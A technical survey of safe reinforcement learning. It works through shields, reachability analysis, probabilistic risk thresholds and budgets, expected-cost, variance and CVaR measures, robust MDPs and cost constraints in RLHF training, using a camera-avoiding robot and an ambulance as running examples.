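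For absolute safety, a shield built on the full safe set *W* permits exactly the policies that have zero risk from a starting state in *W*. An agent that takes only safe actions never leaves *W*, however badly it has learned or however randomly it explores. Any other action could lead to a state from which no policy can rule out failure, so the shield blocks no zero-risk policy. This equivalence does not hold for shields with a risk threshold, because small risks can add up over a run.

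Which states and actions must be avoided depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the model to be coarse, but it must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment could do. Even with a good model, a shield can act only on the state it receives. If a pedestrian in a camera image is misclassified as a shadow, the shield will allow the car to drive on. An agent with no reliable model has to learn one, and may have to run the risks that the shield should prevent in order to do so.

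### Verified bounds in continuous systems

Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program cannot list the states one by one. With continuous random disturbances, any single path may have probability zero, so zero risk no longer means that a violation is impossible. The usual solution is to replace probabilities with a hard bound on what can happen in one step.

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) assume a function *P*<sup>#</sup>(*s*, *a*) that gives a set containing every state the system could reach from *s* after action *a*. They also need a simple backup policy *g* and a region *I* that contains all the starting states and no failure states, and that the system cannot leave while following *g*, even in the worst case. The agent's neural network may propose any action *a*. If all of *P*<sup>#</sup>(*s*,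 *a*) lies inside *I*, the system carries out *a*. Otherwise, it takes the action *g* recommends.

Suppose the cart's position can now take any value, its speed can take any value between 0 and 2, and each move covers between 90% and 110% of the intended distance. The backup policy reduces the speed by 1 at each step, or to 0 if it is already below 1. From speed *v*, the cart then travels at most 1.1 × (*v* − 1) further if *v* is above 1, and no further otherwise. The region *I* therefore consists of the states in which *x* plus this maximum distance is below 6.

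At position 3 and speed 1, the network's output is to accelerate to speed 2. The cart would end up between 4.8 and 5.2 and could travel up to another 1.1 before stopping. In the best case it would stop at 5.7, but in the worst case it would reach 6.3, so the shield brakes instead. From position 2.6, the worst case is 5.9, so the shield lets the cart accelerate.

The sets of reachable states are rarely this easy to calculate. Verification programs enclose them in simple shapes such as boxes, which may include states that the system cannot reach. As Krasowski and colleagues explain, the program may therefore reject a safe action, but it never approves an unsafe one. How many safe actions it rejects depends on how tightly the shapes fit.

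A fixed shield may restrict the agent more than necessary throughout training. Anderson and colleagues therefore let the backup policy and its region change as the agent learns. Repeatedly verifying a neural network would take too long, so their system periodically builds a simpler policy that imitates the network and verifies the simpler policy instead.

### What limits the calculation

Könighofer and colleagues write that current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. Designers can often shrink the problem by dropping details that don't affect safety. In Mason's building, the flags affect the robot's score but not its chance of being caught. His simplified model has 448 states because it combines 7 places with 64 combinations of flags. A shield against capture needs only the 7 places and a "captured" state. Dropping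 the flags also shrinks the full problem from 14,976 states to 234.

Pranger and Könighofer say that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, partly because shields have required a specialised modelling language and a lot of engineering. Their software, TEMPESTPY, removes much of the engineering by connecting an existing shield-building program to the standard Python tools. The user must still write a model, or use a ready-made one for simple grid worlds, and supply a function that translates the agent's observations into model states.

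Continuous systems run into a harder limit. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives every state a safety value *V*(*s*). Let *m*(*s*) be the present safety margin, which is negative in failure states. For the cart on whole-number positions, *m* can be 5 − *x*. The safety value is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible and chance does its worst. In discrete time it satisfies

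$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, m(s),\; \max_{a}\; \min_{s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a)} V(s') \,\Big\}$$

The safe set consists of the states where *V* is zero or more. For the cart with reliable brakes, the solution is *V* = (5 − *x*) − *v*(*v* − 1)/2, where *v*(*v* − 1)/2 is the distance the cart needs to stop. *V* is 1 at (3,2) and −1 at (5,2).

Few systems have such a simple formula, so a computer usually calculates *V* on a grid. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives the total number of grid points as *Mⁿ*, for *M* points in each of *n* dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional grid has a million points and a six-dimensional grid has a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit for this kind of dynamic programming at six continuous dimensions. The robot tasks in their experiments have more than 40 observation dimensions.

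Computing a safety value on a grid is already difficult when the state has six dimensions. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that doing so for a model vehicle took over 115 hours and 2.4 gigabytes, even on a coarsened grid. If each value takes four bytes, that is enough for only about 29 points per dimension. The controller using these values crashed the vehicle before it had finished three laps, because values interpolated between the grid points were too imprecise. The method is therefore exact only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid.

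Neural networks can approximate *V* without a grid. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) obtains candidate safety functions for systems with up to 13 state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. The six-dimension limit therefore applies only to solving the problem on a grid. However, learned safe sets are only approximate and come with no formal guarantee (*Beyond Terminal Constraints*, 2026).

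Some designs recover part of the guarantee. Derajić calculates the distance to the obstacles directly and trains the network to predict only how much to subtract from that distance to account for the robot's dynamics. Because this correction is never negative, the predicted safe set cannot include an obstacle that the robot has detected, however inaccurate the network is. The set can still include states from which a collision is unavoidable if the network underestimates the correction.

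Oh and colleagues tested two shields based on learned safety functions while a simulated car learned to reach a goal or circle a track. The first shield relied on the network's safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than ordinary training. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a stop without an accident. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. This method requires an accurate simulator and a state in which the car is certain to remain safe, such as standing still, but it doesn't require knowledge of the whole safe set.

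## Risk as the probability of a safety violation

A shield that allowed no risk would keep Mason's robot out of every room behind a camera. The owners will accept some chance of capture to get more flags, so they need a way to measure that chance.

Mason measured risk by the probability of a violation alone. The standard definition also includes the consequence, but Mason treated it as constant because any violation fails the mission. If risk is likelihood *p* times consequence *c*, a constant *c* doesn't affect which of two policies is riskier, so comparing *p* is enough. The assumption fits the robot example, because the owners lose an expensive machine whichever camera catches it.

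### Error states

The same idea appears earlier in reinforcement learning. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first published in 2005) defines risk as the probability that a policy leads to an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki credit the definition to a 2001 paper by Geibel. Most other work on risk at the time dealt with how much the return varies or how low it can fall.

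Geibel and Wysotzki's motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield. They thought it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the return, for instance when lives are at stake, so they treat risk separately, maximising the return while holding the risk below a threshold that the user chooses. They leave the consequence out of the risk because they don't want to trade it against output, whereas Mason leaves it out because he assumes it never varies. Neither reason helps to compare the severity of a small leak with that of an explosion.

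In symbols, with *F* as the set of failure states, the risk of policy π from state *s* is

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(S_t \in F \text{ for some } t \ge 0 \;\big|\; S_0 = s\big)$$

Geibel and Wysotzki end each run at its first failure and assign a cost of 1 to a run that fails and 0 to a run that doesn't. The expected cost of a run is therefore the probability of failure, so an algorithm that estimates returns can also estimate risk. This works only without discounting, because discounting would make later failures look less likely than they are.

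Their learning algorithm looks for the policy that maximises ξ*V* − ρ, where *V* is the expected return, ρ is the risk, and ξ is a weight that starts at 0. At first only risk counts, so the agent learns a policy with roughly the lowest possible risk, which shows whether any policy can meet the threshold. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step until the risk in some state would exceed the threshold.

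The algorithm was tested on a grid of 36 squares, with 11 error squares along two edges. Each move had a 0.21 chance of going in a wrong direction, and the risk threshold was 0.13. The policy with the highest return exceeded this threshold when started from two of the other 25 squares, while the algorithm's policy stayed below it from all 25.

If the algorithm discounts risk and return equally, maximising ξ*V* − ρ gives the same policies as subtracting 1/ξ from the reward at each failure. In that case, the method automatically searches for the size of the penalty, a task Mason feared would take a designer long trial and error.

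### Calculating the risk of a policy

If the transition probabilities are known, nobody needs to estimate the risk from runs. For a fixed policy, it follows from one equation per state:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in F \\ 0 & \text{if } \pi \text{ can never reach } F \text{ from } s \\ \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho^{\pi}(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

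In the last line, the current risk is the average of the risks at the possible next states, weighted by the probability of each state.

Suppose the robot is in HallB, intends to fetch flag B from RoomB, and will then leave through RoomD. Once it is back in HallB with the flag, no cameras remain on its route, so its risk is 0. In RoomB, it still has to pass the camera once, so its risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. In HallB before the trip, its risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975.

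The calculation can go wrong without the second line of the formula. For a robot that stands still in HallA forever, the third line reduces to ρ = ρ, which any number satisfies, although the correct value is 0.

To find the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, a program replaces the average over the policy's actions with a minimum over all available actions:

$$\rho_{\min}(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho_{\min}(s')$$

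Failure states again have a risk of 1. When there are several solutions, the smallest is correct. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest risk. In Mason's building, the lowest risk of capture is 0 because the robot can avoid the cameras, and the highest is 1 because it can walk back and forth past a camera until it is caught.

These two extremes give little information about any particular policy, so Mason fixed a policy before checking it. His simplified model allows about 4 × 10⁹⁹ policies, far too many to check. He generated 10,000 at random and checked each with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Generating and checking a policy took 272 milliseconds on average.

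PRISM calculates the probability from the whole model, so it includes every path, however rare, but the result's accuracy depends on the model's. Testing doesn't require a model, but it takes many runs to establish that a risk is small. Even 3,000 missions without a capture would show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk per mission is below about 0.001.

### Stating a risk requirement in PCTL

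Mason wrote his requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds an operator **P** for probability to the temporal operators used for safety properties. The robot's first requirement is

$$\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.75}\,[\,\mathbf{F}\ \text{goal}\,]$$

This formula means "the probability that the robot eventually reaches the goal is at least 0.75". Replacing "≥ 0.75" with "=?" makes the model checker compute the probability itself, and writing **F** with "≤ 100" adds a deadline of 100 steps. PCTL can also express an order of events. One of Mason's general examples is **P**≥0.99 [¬retry **U** goal], where **U** means "until". It requires that, with a probability of at least 0.99, the system reaches its goal without first entering a state where it has to retry.

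The owners' requirement, **P**≥0.75 [**F** goal], concerns reaching the goal rather than avoiding capture. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the probability of reaching a goal equals 1 minus the risk only if every run ends in either a goal or an error. A robot that idles in HallA reaches neither, so it satisfies **P**≤0.25 [**F** captured] but violates **P**≥0.75 [**F** goal]. The owners' requirement is stricter because it limits the risk of capture to 0.25 and also makes the robot finish its mission.

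### The risk of each flag route

A robot that fetches a flag from a dead end passes the same camera twice, and it must avoid capture both times. The probability of reaching the goal is the product of the probabilities of getting past each camera. These are the results for several routes that end at the goal, if the robot always crosses at the best-hidden spot:

| Guarded rooms visited | Calculation | Probability of reaching the goal | Risk of capture |
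|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cameras | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RoomB | 0.95² | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| RoomA | 0.94² | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| RoomB and RoomC | 0.95⁴ | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| RoomA and RoomB | 0.94² × 0.95² | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| RoomC and RoomE | 0.95² × 0.93² | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| RoomB, RoomC and RoomE | 0.95⁴ × 0.93² | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All four | 0.94² × 0.95⁴ × 0.93² | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The owners' limit of 0.75 therefore rules out the two longest routes in the table. Mason selected three verified policies for his learning experiments. Their probabilities of reaching the goal are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.78, which match the routes through RoomB alone, through RoomB and RoomC, and through RoomC and RoomE.

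After training under each of the three policies, the robot reached the goal at the predicted rates of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.78. Mason repeated each experiment five times and tested every final policy in 10,000 missions. Without the restrictions, the robot failed the requirement, reaching the goal in 72% of missions even after 20 million training episodes.

The verified figures assume that the robot has already found the hidden spots. If it crossed RoomB's doorway in direct view of the camera, its chance of getting in and out would be 0.85², or about 0.72, so this room alone would put it below the limit. Mason acknowledged that a policy may not meet the safety requirements if the agent hasn't learned enough. These three figures therefore describe the finished policies, and the risk during training can be much higher.

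Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each crossing is an independent trial. Suppose instead that a guard watches the screens on one day in twenty and catches anyone who passes on those days. Each crossing still has a risk of 0.05, but four crossings on the same day also have a total risk of 0.05, since the guard watches either all of them or none. The model can give the correct total only if its state includes whether the guard is on duty.

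### Whether "never" is compatible with a threshold

Mason's definition of safety requires that an undesirable event never occur. If that event is capture, a policy with a risk of 0.22 is unsafe by this definition but acceptable under the owners' requirement.

A defender of the definition could say that "never" applies to breaching the threshold, so the undesirable event is the probability of reaching the goal falling below 0.75. PRISM established that this probability is at least 0.75 for the three selected policies, and the result is certain as long as the model is right. This defence has some merit, because proving that a risk is at most 0.25 is different from hoping that it is.

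However, no event during a mission breaches the threshold. A mission may end in capture, but this doesn't show whether the policy's risk was 0.22 or 0.30. The requirement therefore has no bad prefix and isn't a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, even though the word "never" in the defence comes from that definition in formal verification.

The defence also makes Mason's definition of risk useless. He defines risk as the probability of a safety violation. If a violation means breaching the threshold, a given policy in a given model either breaches it or doesn't, so its risk can only be 1 or 0. The figure of 0.22 is a risk only if the violation is capture.

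The terms are more consistent if capture is the violation, 0.22 is the risk, and a policy is safe when its risk is no higher than a stated threshold. Requiring that a violation "never" occur then means setting the threshold to zero. Mason's definition of optimality already suggests a threshold, since it refers to the reward achievable "within the threshold of satisfying safety".

In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) include the threshold in their definition. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the probability that it stays inside a set of safe states throughout a run is at least 1 − δ. They say that even one collision is unacceptable for a self-driving car and that a policy would ideally be safe in every possible run. They consider this ambitious, however, and settle for a high probability. In their terms, the robot's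 owners need a policy that is at least 0.75-safe.

### Why a risk needs a period

Chen and colleagues define safety over a fixed number of steps. The length matters a great deal, because small risks accumulate. If an agent has the same risk *p* at every step, its risk over *n* steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.001, the probability of at least one violation is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 steps and 99% over 5,000 steps. For any *p* above zero, this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

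The robot's requirement doesn't state a period because reaching the goal ends the mission. But the owners may want to use the robot again, and a robot with a 0.78 chance of surviving each mission has about a 0.08 chance of surviving ten. A threshold of 0.75 may be reasonable for one urgent rescue, but it would be a poor choice for daily patrols.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) aimed to keep the probability of a violation in a ten-second episode on real robots to at most 0.1 for a humanoid and 0.05 for a small drone. For the walking humanoid, violations included letting its base drop below 0.67 metres and leaning too far. If a humanoid had a risk of exactly 0.1 in every ten seconds, independently of what happened before, it would have a 47% chance of at least one violation in a minute.

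Their training method uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. The humanoid makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, so limiting the expected number to 0.1 allows an average of 0.0002 unsafe steps per decision. They found that penalising a whole episode for any violation tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse, so they used a cost for each step instead.

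Mestres and colleagues also discounted the costs by a factor of 0.99 because this worked better in practice. The discount weakens the guarantee so much that, over 500 steps, their formula limits the probability of a violation only to about 3, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. They acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees are loose and that the robots were safer in practice than the theory implies. The targets of 0.1 and 0.05 are therefore design goals rather than proven limits.

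Mason's second case study shows that a probability per run can also be a poor substitute for a requirement about time. A computer system guides a person with dementia through handwashing and calls a caregiver if the person makes too many mistakes. Mason wanted the caregiver to be present at least once every one to four days. Assuming five washes a day, he required the probability of a call to be between 0.05 and 0.2 per wash. At 0.05, the system makes one call every four days on average. But if the washes are independent, about 36% of four-day periods will pass without a call (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so the requirement doesn't guarantee regular visits.

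### Risk budgets for shields

A shield can enforce a threshold by blocking any action whose risk exceeds it, where the risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. But if the shield checks each action separately, the risks can still add up without limit. In Mason's building, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would allow a hidden crossing into RoomB, since the robot could then stay there safely. It would allow the crossing back for the same reason, and then another visit. A robot that kept crossing would almost certainly be caught eventually, even though no single action exceeded the threshold.

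Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Their system has a task policy, which pursues reward, and a backup policy, which tries to avoid violations. At step *t*, the shield allows the task policy's action only if taking it and then following the backup policy has a risk below ε*ₜ*. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The designer chooses the step limits so that they add up to no more than a total ε:

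$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \varepsilon_t \le \varepsilon$$

For a run of *T* steps, each limit can simply be ε/*T*. For a run with no fixed end, the limits have to shrink. One series that Goodall and Belardinelli suggest is

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}$$

where π is the number 3.14159…, not a policy. If ε is 0.25, the first four limits are about 0.152, 0.038, 0.017 and 0.009, and the whole infinite series adds up to exactly 0.25.

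The proof that the total stays within budget uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The proof assigns each violation to the last action that the shield allowed the task policy to take before it. A violation assigned to step *t* either results directly from that action or happens while the backup policy is acting afterwards. The shield has already checked that the probability of such a violation is below ε*ₜ*, so the sum over all steps is at most ε. The events don't have to be independent, so the argument would also cover a guard who watches on some days and not on others, provided that the shield calculates each risk correctly.

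But the argument leaves out violations that happen before the task policy has taken any action. The theorem in *RECREG* requires only that the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε, and this isn't enough. Suppose that ε is 0.10, split equally over ten steps, and that the robot starts in view of a camera and has a 9.9% chance of being captured whatever it does. The first step's limit is 0.01, so the backup policy acts and takes that risk. If the robot survives and the backup policy is then completely safe, the task policy can take a risk of just under 1% at each of the nine remaining steps. The total risk is about 18%, well above the 10% limit. In general, the total risk can approach 2ε. The theorem holds if the backup policy's risk at the start is no greater than the first step's limit, ε₀.

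A fixed schedule can also be far too strict. Mason's learning runs allowed up to 10,000 steps. Dividing a budget of 0.25 equally among them would allow a risk of only 0.000025 per step, too little to cross any guarded doorway. The shrinking series would allow a crossing with a risk of 0.05 only at the very first step, before the robot could reach RoomB. The robot would then have to give up flags it could have collected well within its total budget.

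Goodall and Belardinelli call an equal split typically overly conservative and describe a running account as an alternative. After each step, the shield subtracts only the immediate risk that the agent has just taken, and then adjusts for the fact that the agent survived. If the remaining budget is *b* and the immediate risk is *r*, the new budget is

$$b' = \frac{b - r}{1 - r}$$

The robot starts with a risk budget of 0.25. After one crossing with a risk of 0.05 it has 0.211 left, and after a second it has 0.169. Waiting in a hall uses none of this budget, so it no longer matters when the robot reaches a doorway.

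In four small test problems with known transition probabilities, the *RECREG* shield had to keep runs safe with probabilities of at least 0.96, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. The measured probabilities were 0.951, 1.000, 0.997 and 0.997. The first is 0.009 below the required level, which is within the reported margin of error.

Even if the shield accounts for risk correctly, the robot may get stranded. After visiting RoomB and RoomC, the robot has a risk budget of 0.079. Entering RoomA carries a risk of 0.06, which leaves 0.020, too little to get back out. A backup policy that only avoids capture would then keep the robot in RoomA forever, within its risk limit but unable to reach the goal. If the backup policy also has to bring the robot home, the shield counts the risk of both entering and leaving before the robot goes in. The combined risk is 0.116, which exceeds the budget, so the shield doesn't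 let the robot enter RoomA.

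## Measures of risk that count severity, frequency or rare bad outcomes

Mason's definition of risk treats all violations alike, which suits the robot better than an ambulance. It also ignores repeated violations, although an ambulance can brake too hard thirty times on one trip. If its designers measure only the probability of at least one violation, the learning algorithm can't improve a trip's result by making the ambulance brake gently after the first hard stop.

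Suppose a run of policy X has a 1% chance of causing 100 violations and otherwise causes none, while a run of policy Y has a 50% chance of causing a single violation. Y is fifty times as likely as X to cause a violation (0.5 against 0.01), but X has twice the expected number of violations (0.01 × 100 = 1 against 0.5). Which policy looks safer therefore depends on the measure.

The right ranking depends on the harm. If each violation is a scratch that costs $200 to repaint, Y is cheaper, averaging $100 a run against $200 for X. If the operator loses its licence after a single violation, the other 99 make no difference and X is far better.

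### Expected cost and its budget

A constrained MDP adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) to the ordinary model and limits the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d, \qquad \text{where } C = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} c(S_t,A_t)$$

Here *G* is the discounted return of a run, *C* is its discounted total cost, and *d* is the budget. With a cost of 1 per violation and no discounting, the total is the number of violations. The designer can also assign higher costs to more severe violations, for example 1 for a jolt and 500 for a collision, and set a separate budget for each cost.

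This constraint is so common partly because it is convenient. An expected cost has the same form as an expected return, so algorithms built for returns also work for costs. Many of these algorithms must calculate how a small change in the policy would change the constrained quantity. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers had no ready formula for this when the quantity was a probability, and suggest that this may be why researchers normally use cumulative costs.

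A budget can permit violations in every run. With *d* = 1, a policy that causes one violation per run is acceptable, and so is X, whose violations all fall in one run out of a hundred. If a collision has a cost of 500, the same budget allows one collision in every 500 trips. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that expected costs spread the danger of one moment over the whole run. A self-driving car must keep a safe distance at all times, and keeping well back for the rest of the journey doesn't make up for a crash.

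The objection is much weaker for costs where a good day makes up for a bad one, such as brake wear, fuel and delay. An ambulance service that makes thousands of trips a year pays for the total wear on its brakes, and it hardly matters which trips caused it. The ambulance's designers can therefore use a budget for wear and delay, and a separate limit on the probability of a collision. Resource use also suits a budget, and García and Fernández mention a tax-collection system at New York State's tax department whose constraints included limits on resources.

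### From a cap on the number to a cap on the probability

Mestres and colleagues relied on the fact that a small enough budget also limits the probability of a violation. This follows from Markov's inequality, which holds for any cost *C* that is never negative and any *a* above zero:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}$$

The inequality holds because replacing each run's cost with *a* if it is at least *a*, and with 0 if it is less, never raises that cost. The new average, *a* × ℙ(*C* ≥ *a*), therefore cannot exceed the old one. If *N* is the number of violations and *a* is 1, the inequality becomes ℙ(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ 𝔼[*N*], so a budget of 0.05 violations per run on average keeps the probability of any violation at or below 0.05. Both sides equal 0.5 for Y, but for X the inequality only gives an upper limit of 1, which every probability satisfies.

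A cap on the probability of any violation in a run does not by itself cap the expected number of violations. X has a probability of only 0.01 but averages one violation per run. If its bad runs contained 10,000 violations each, the average would be 100 and the probability would still be 0.01. Only the length of the run limits the average. If a run has *T* steps with at most one violation per step, the expected number is at most *T* times the probability.

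Enforcing a probability threshold through a small budget can therefore reduce reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy within such a budget never gets more reward than the best policy within the probability threshold. The budget also rules out policies that, like X, concentrate their violations in a few runs. The two requirements are equivalent when the threshold is zero.

*SteinGate* (2026) covers both measures by limiting the expected value of *h*(*C*), where *h* is a function the designer chooses. If *h*(*C*) = *C*, the limit is an ordinary budget. If *h* jumps from 0 to 1 at some cost, the limit is on the probability of reaching that cost. *SteinGate* uses smooth functions, which can approximate such a jump.

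### Variance and the worst case

Some designers measure risk by how much the return varies. If *G* is the return of one run, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - \mathbb{E}[G])^2\big]$$

A designer can subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return, or set an upper limit on the variance. Both methods suit people who value predictable results. García and Fernández give the example of a firm that operates conservatively to avoid bankruptcy, even though doing so probably lowers its expected profit.

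Variance is a poor measure of safety. It penalises unexpectedly good runs as much as bad ones, and García and Fernández warn that it can understate the risk from rare but severe events. A dangerous policy can also have no variance. In Mason's building, a robot that paces through a guarded doorway until a camera catches it, without ever picking up a flag, gets the same score every time. Its variance is therefore zero, the same as that of a robot that takes the camera-free route to the goal.

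In 1994, Heger proposed judging each policy by its worst possible run:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\omega \in \Omega^{\pi}} G(\omega)$$

Here Ω^π is the set of runs that policy π could produce. In Heger's example, which García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ, while another has 310 + 2γ for both. Choosing the second policy lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst return by 266, which is worthwhile if a low return means a wrecked machine.

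Heger's version of Q-learning lowers its estimate for an action whenever the outcome is worse than expected and never raises it again, so a single unlucky outcome counts against the action permanently. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

Like the algorithm for the safe set, the criterion ignores how unlikely a bad outcome is. Any ambulance trip could end in a fatal crash, so all policies that drive at all may have the same worst case. The criterion then cannot distinguish a careful driver from a reckless one.

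### The mean of the worst few per cent

Heger also suggested a milder criterion that ignores the worst returns if their combined probability is below a chosen level. This amounts to judging a policy by a quantile of its results, known in finance as value at risk. A quantile does not measure how bad the ignored outcomes are. For example, 99% of X's runs have no violations, so the 95% quantile of its number of violations is 0, and it would still be 0 if each bad run contained a million.

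Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes. For a cost *C* and a worst fraction α, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_C(q)\,dq = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

where *Q*(*q*) is the *q* quantile of the cost. With α = 0.05, the worst 5% of X's runs consist of the 1% that have 100 violations and another 4% that have none, so the mean is 20. For Y it is 1. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and shrinking it towards 0 gives the worst case.

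| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one violation | 0.01 | 0.5 | X |
| Expected number of violations | 1 | 0.5 | Y |
| Variance of the number | 99 | 0.25 | Y |
| Largest possible number | 100 | 1 | Y |
| 95% quantile of the number | 0 | 1 | X |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 20 | 1 | Y |

The second form of the definition is useful in training because an algorithm can adjust the threshold η and the policy together, without first sorting the runs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with rewards in place of costs. The paper also describes CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or beyond the quantile, but this gives the wrong value when many outcomes equal the quantile. For X, it would average over every run and give 1 instead of 20.

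Supporters of CVaR value it because it accounts for rare, severe failures and because α adjusts the level of caution. Liu and colleagues recommend a small α for medical or legal advice and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes answers less useful. A limit on CVaR also limits the probability of exceeding that limit. If the average cost of the worst 5% of runs is at most *L*, then no more than 5% of runs can have a cost above *L*.

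The main practical difficulty is a shortage of data. With α = 0.01, only ten runs out of a thousand count towards the estimate, and a failure that happens once in a million runs will probably not be among them.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Except for the worst case, the measures above are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. A capture risk of 0.05 may be estimated from 100,000 test crossings or from 100, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

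Suppose the robot's owners observed 100 crossings at each of RoomB's and RoomC's doorways, always at the best-hidden spot, and saw five captures at each doorway. At 95% confidence, the risk per crossing could be from about 0.02 to 0.11 at each doorway. A trip to both rooms takes four crossings, so its total risk is about 8% if both doorways are at the low end and 37% if both are at the high end. The best estimate, 19%, is below the owners' limit of 25%, but they can't be confident that the true risk is also below it.

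Averaging over the possible values would produce a single probability again, but it would hide the difference between an uncertain risk and a known one. More test crossings can narrow the range of an uncertain risk, but they don't make a camera with a known risk of 0.05 any less dangerous.

A robust MDP keeps the uncertainty separate. Instead of one set of transition probabilities, it has a set *P* of models that might be true, and the designer looks for the policy with the best expected return under the least favourable model:

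$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[G]$$

Unlike Heger's criterion, this criterion takes the worst case over models and averages over the runs within each model. The owners can treat risk in the same way by assuming a risk of 0.11 at each doorway. The trip to both rooms is then too dangerous, but a trip to RoomB alone remains acceptable, with a risk of 21%. The guarantee covers only the models in *P*, but if *P* includes every conceivable model, the robot will stay away from the cameras.

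### Cost limits in the training of language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences between answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the constrained MDP to this process. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model's output should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

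Their stated goal was that no answer should have a positive cost. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they settled for a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and a larger *d* makes the limit stricter. They began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts added along the way, the figure was 2.45%. The averaged constraint remains in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

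When costs can be negative, an average below zero does not by itself cap the share of harmful answers. Markov's inequality can't supply a cap because it requires costs that are never negative. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, but half the answers are unsafe. The paper calls this problem "safety compensation", and counting violations avoids it.

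This also happened in their experiments, where one model had an average cost below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the averaged constraint did not make it safer. Peng and colleagues then replaced the cost *C* with max(*C*, 0), so that very safe answers could no longer offset harmful ones, and the number of unsafe answers fell. The average of max(*C*, 0) is zero only if the model never gives an answer with a positive cost. Training lowers this average but may not bring it to zero.

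*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty in estimating the average cost. The method tests the finished model on held-out data, computes an upper confidence bound on its expected cost, and returns the model only if that bound is within the limit. Suppose 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2. The 95% upper bound is about 0.004, so with a limit of zero the model fails the test even though its average cost is below the limit.

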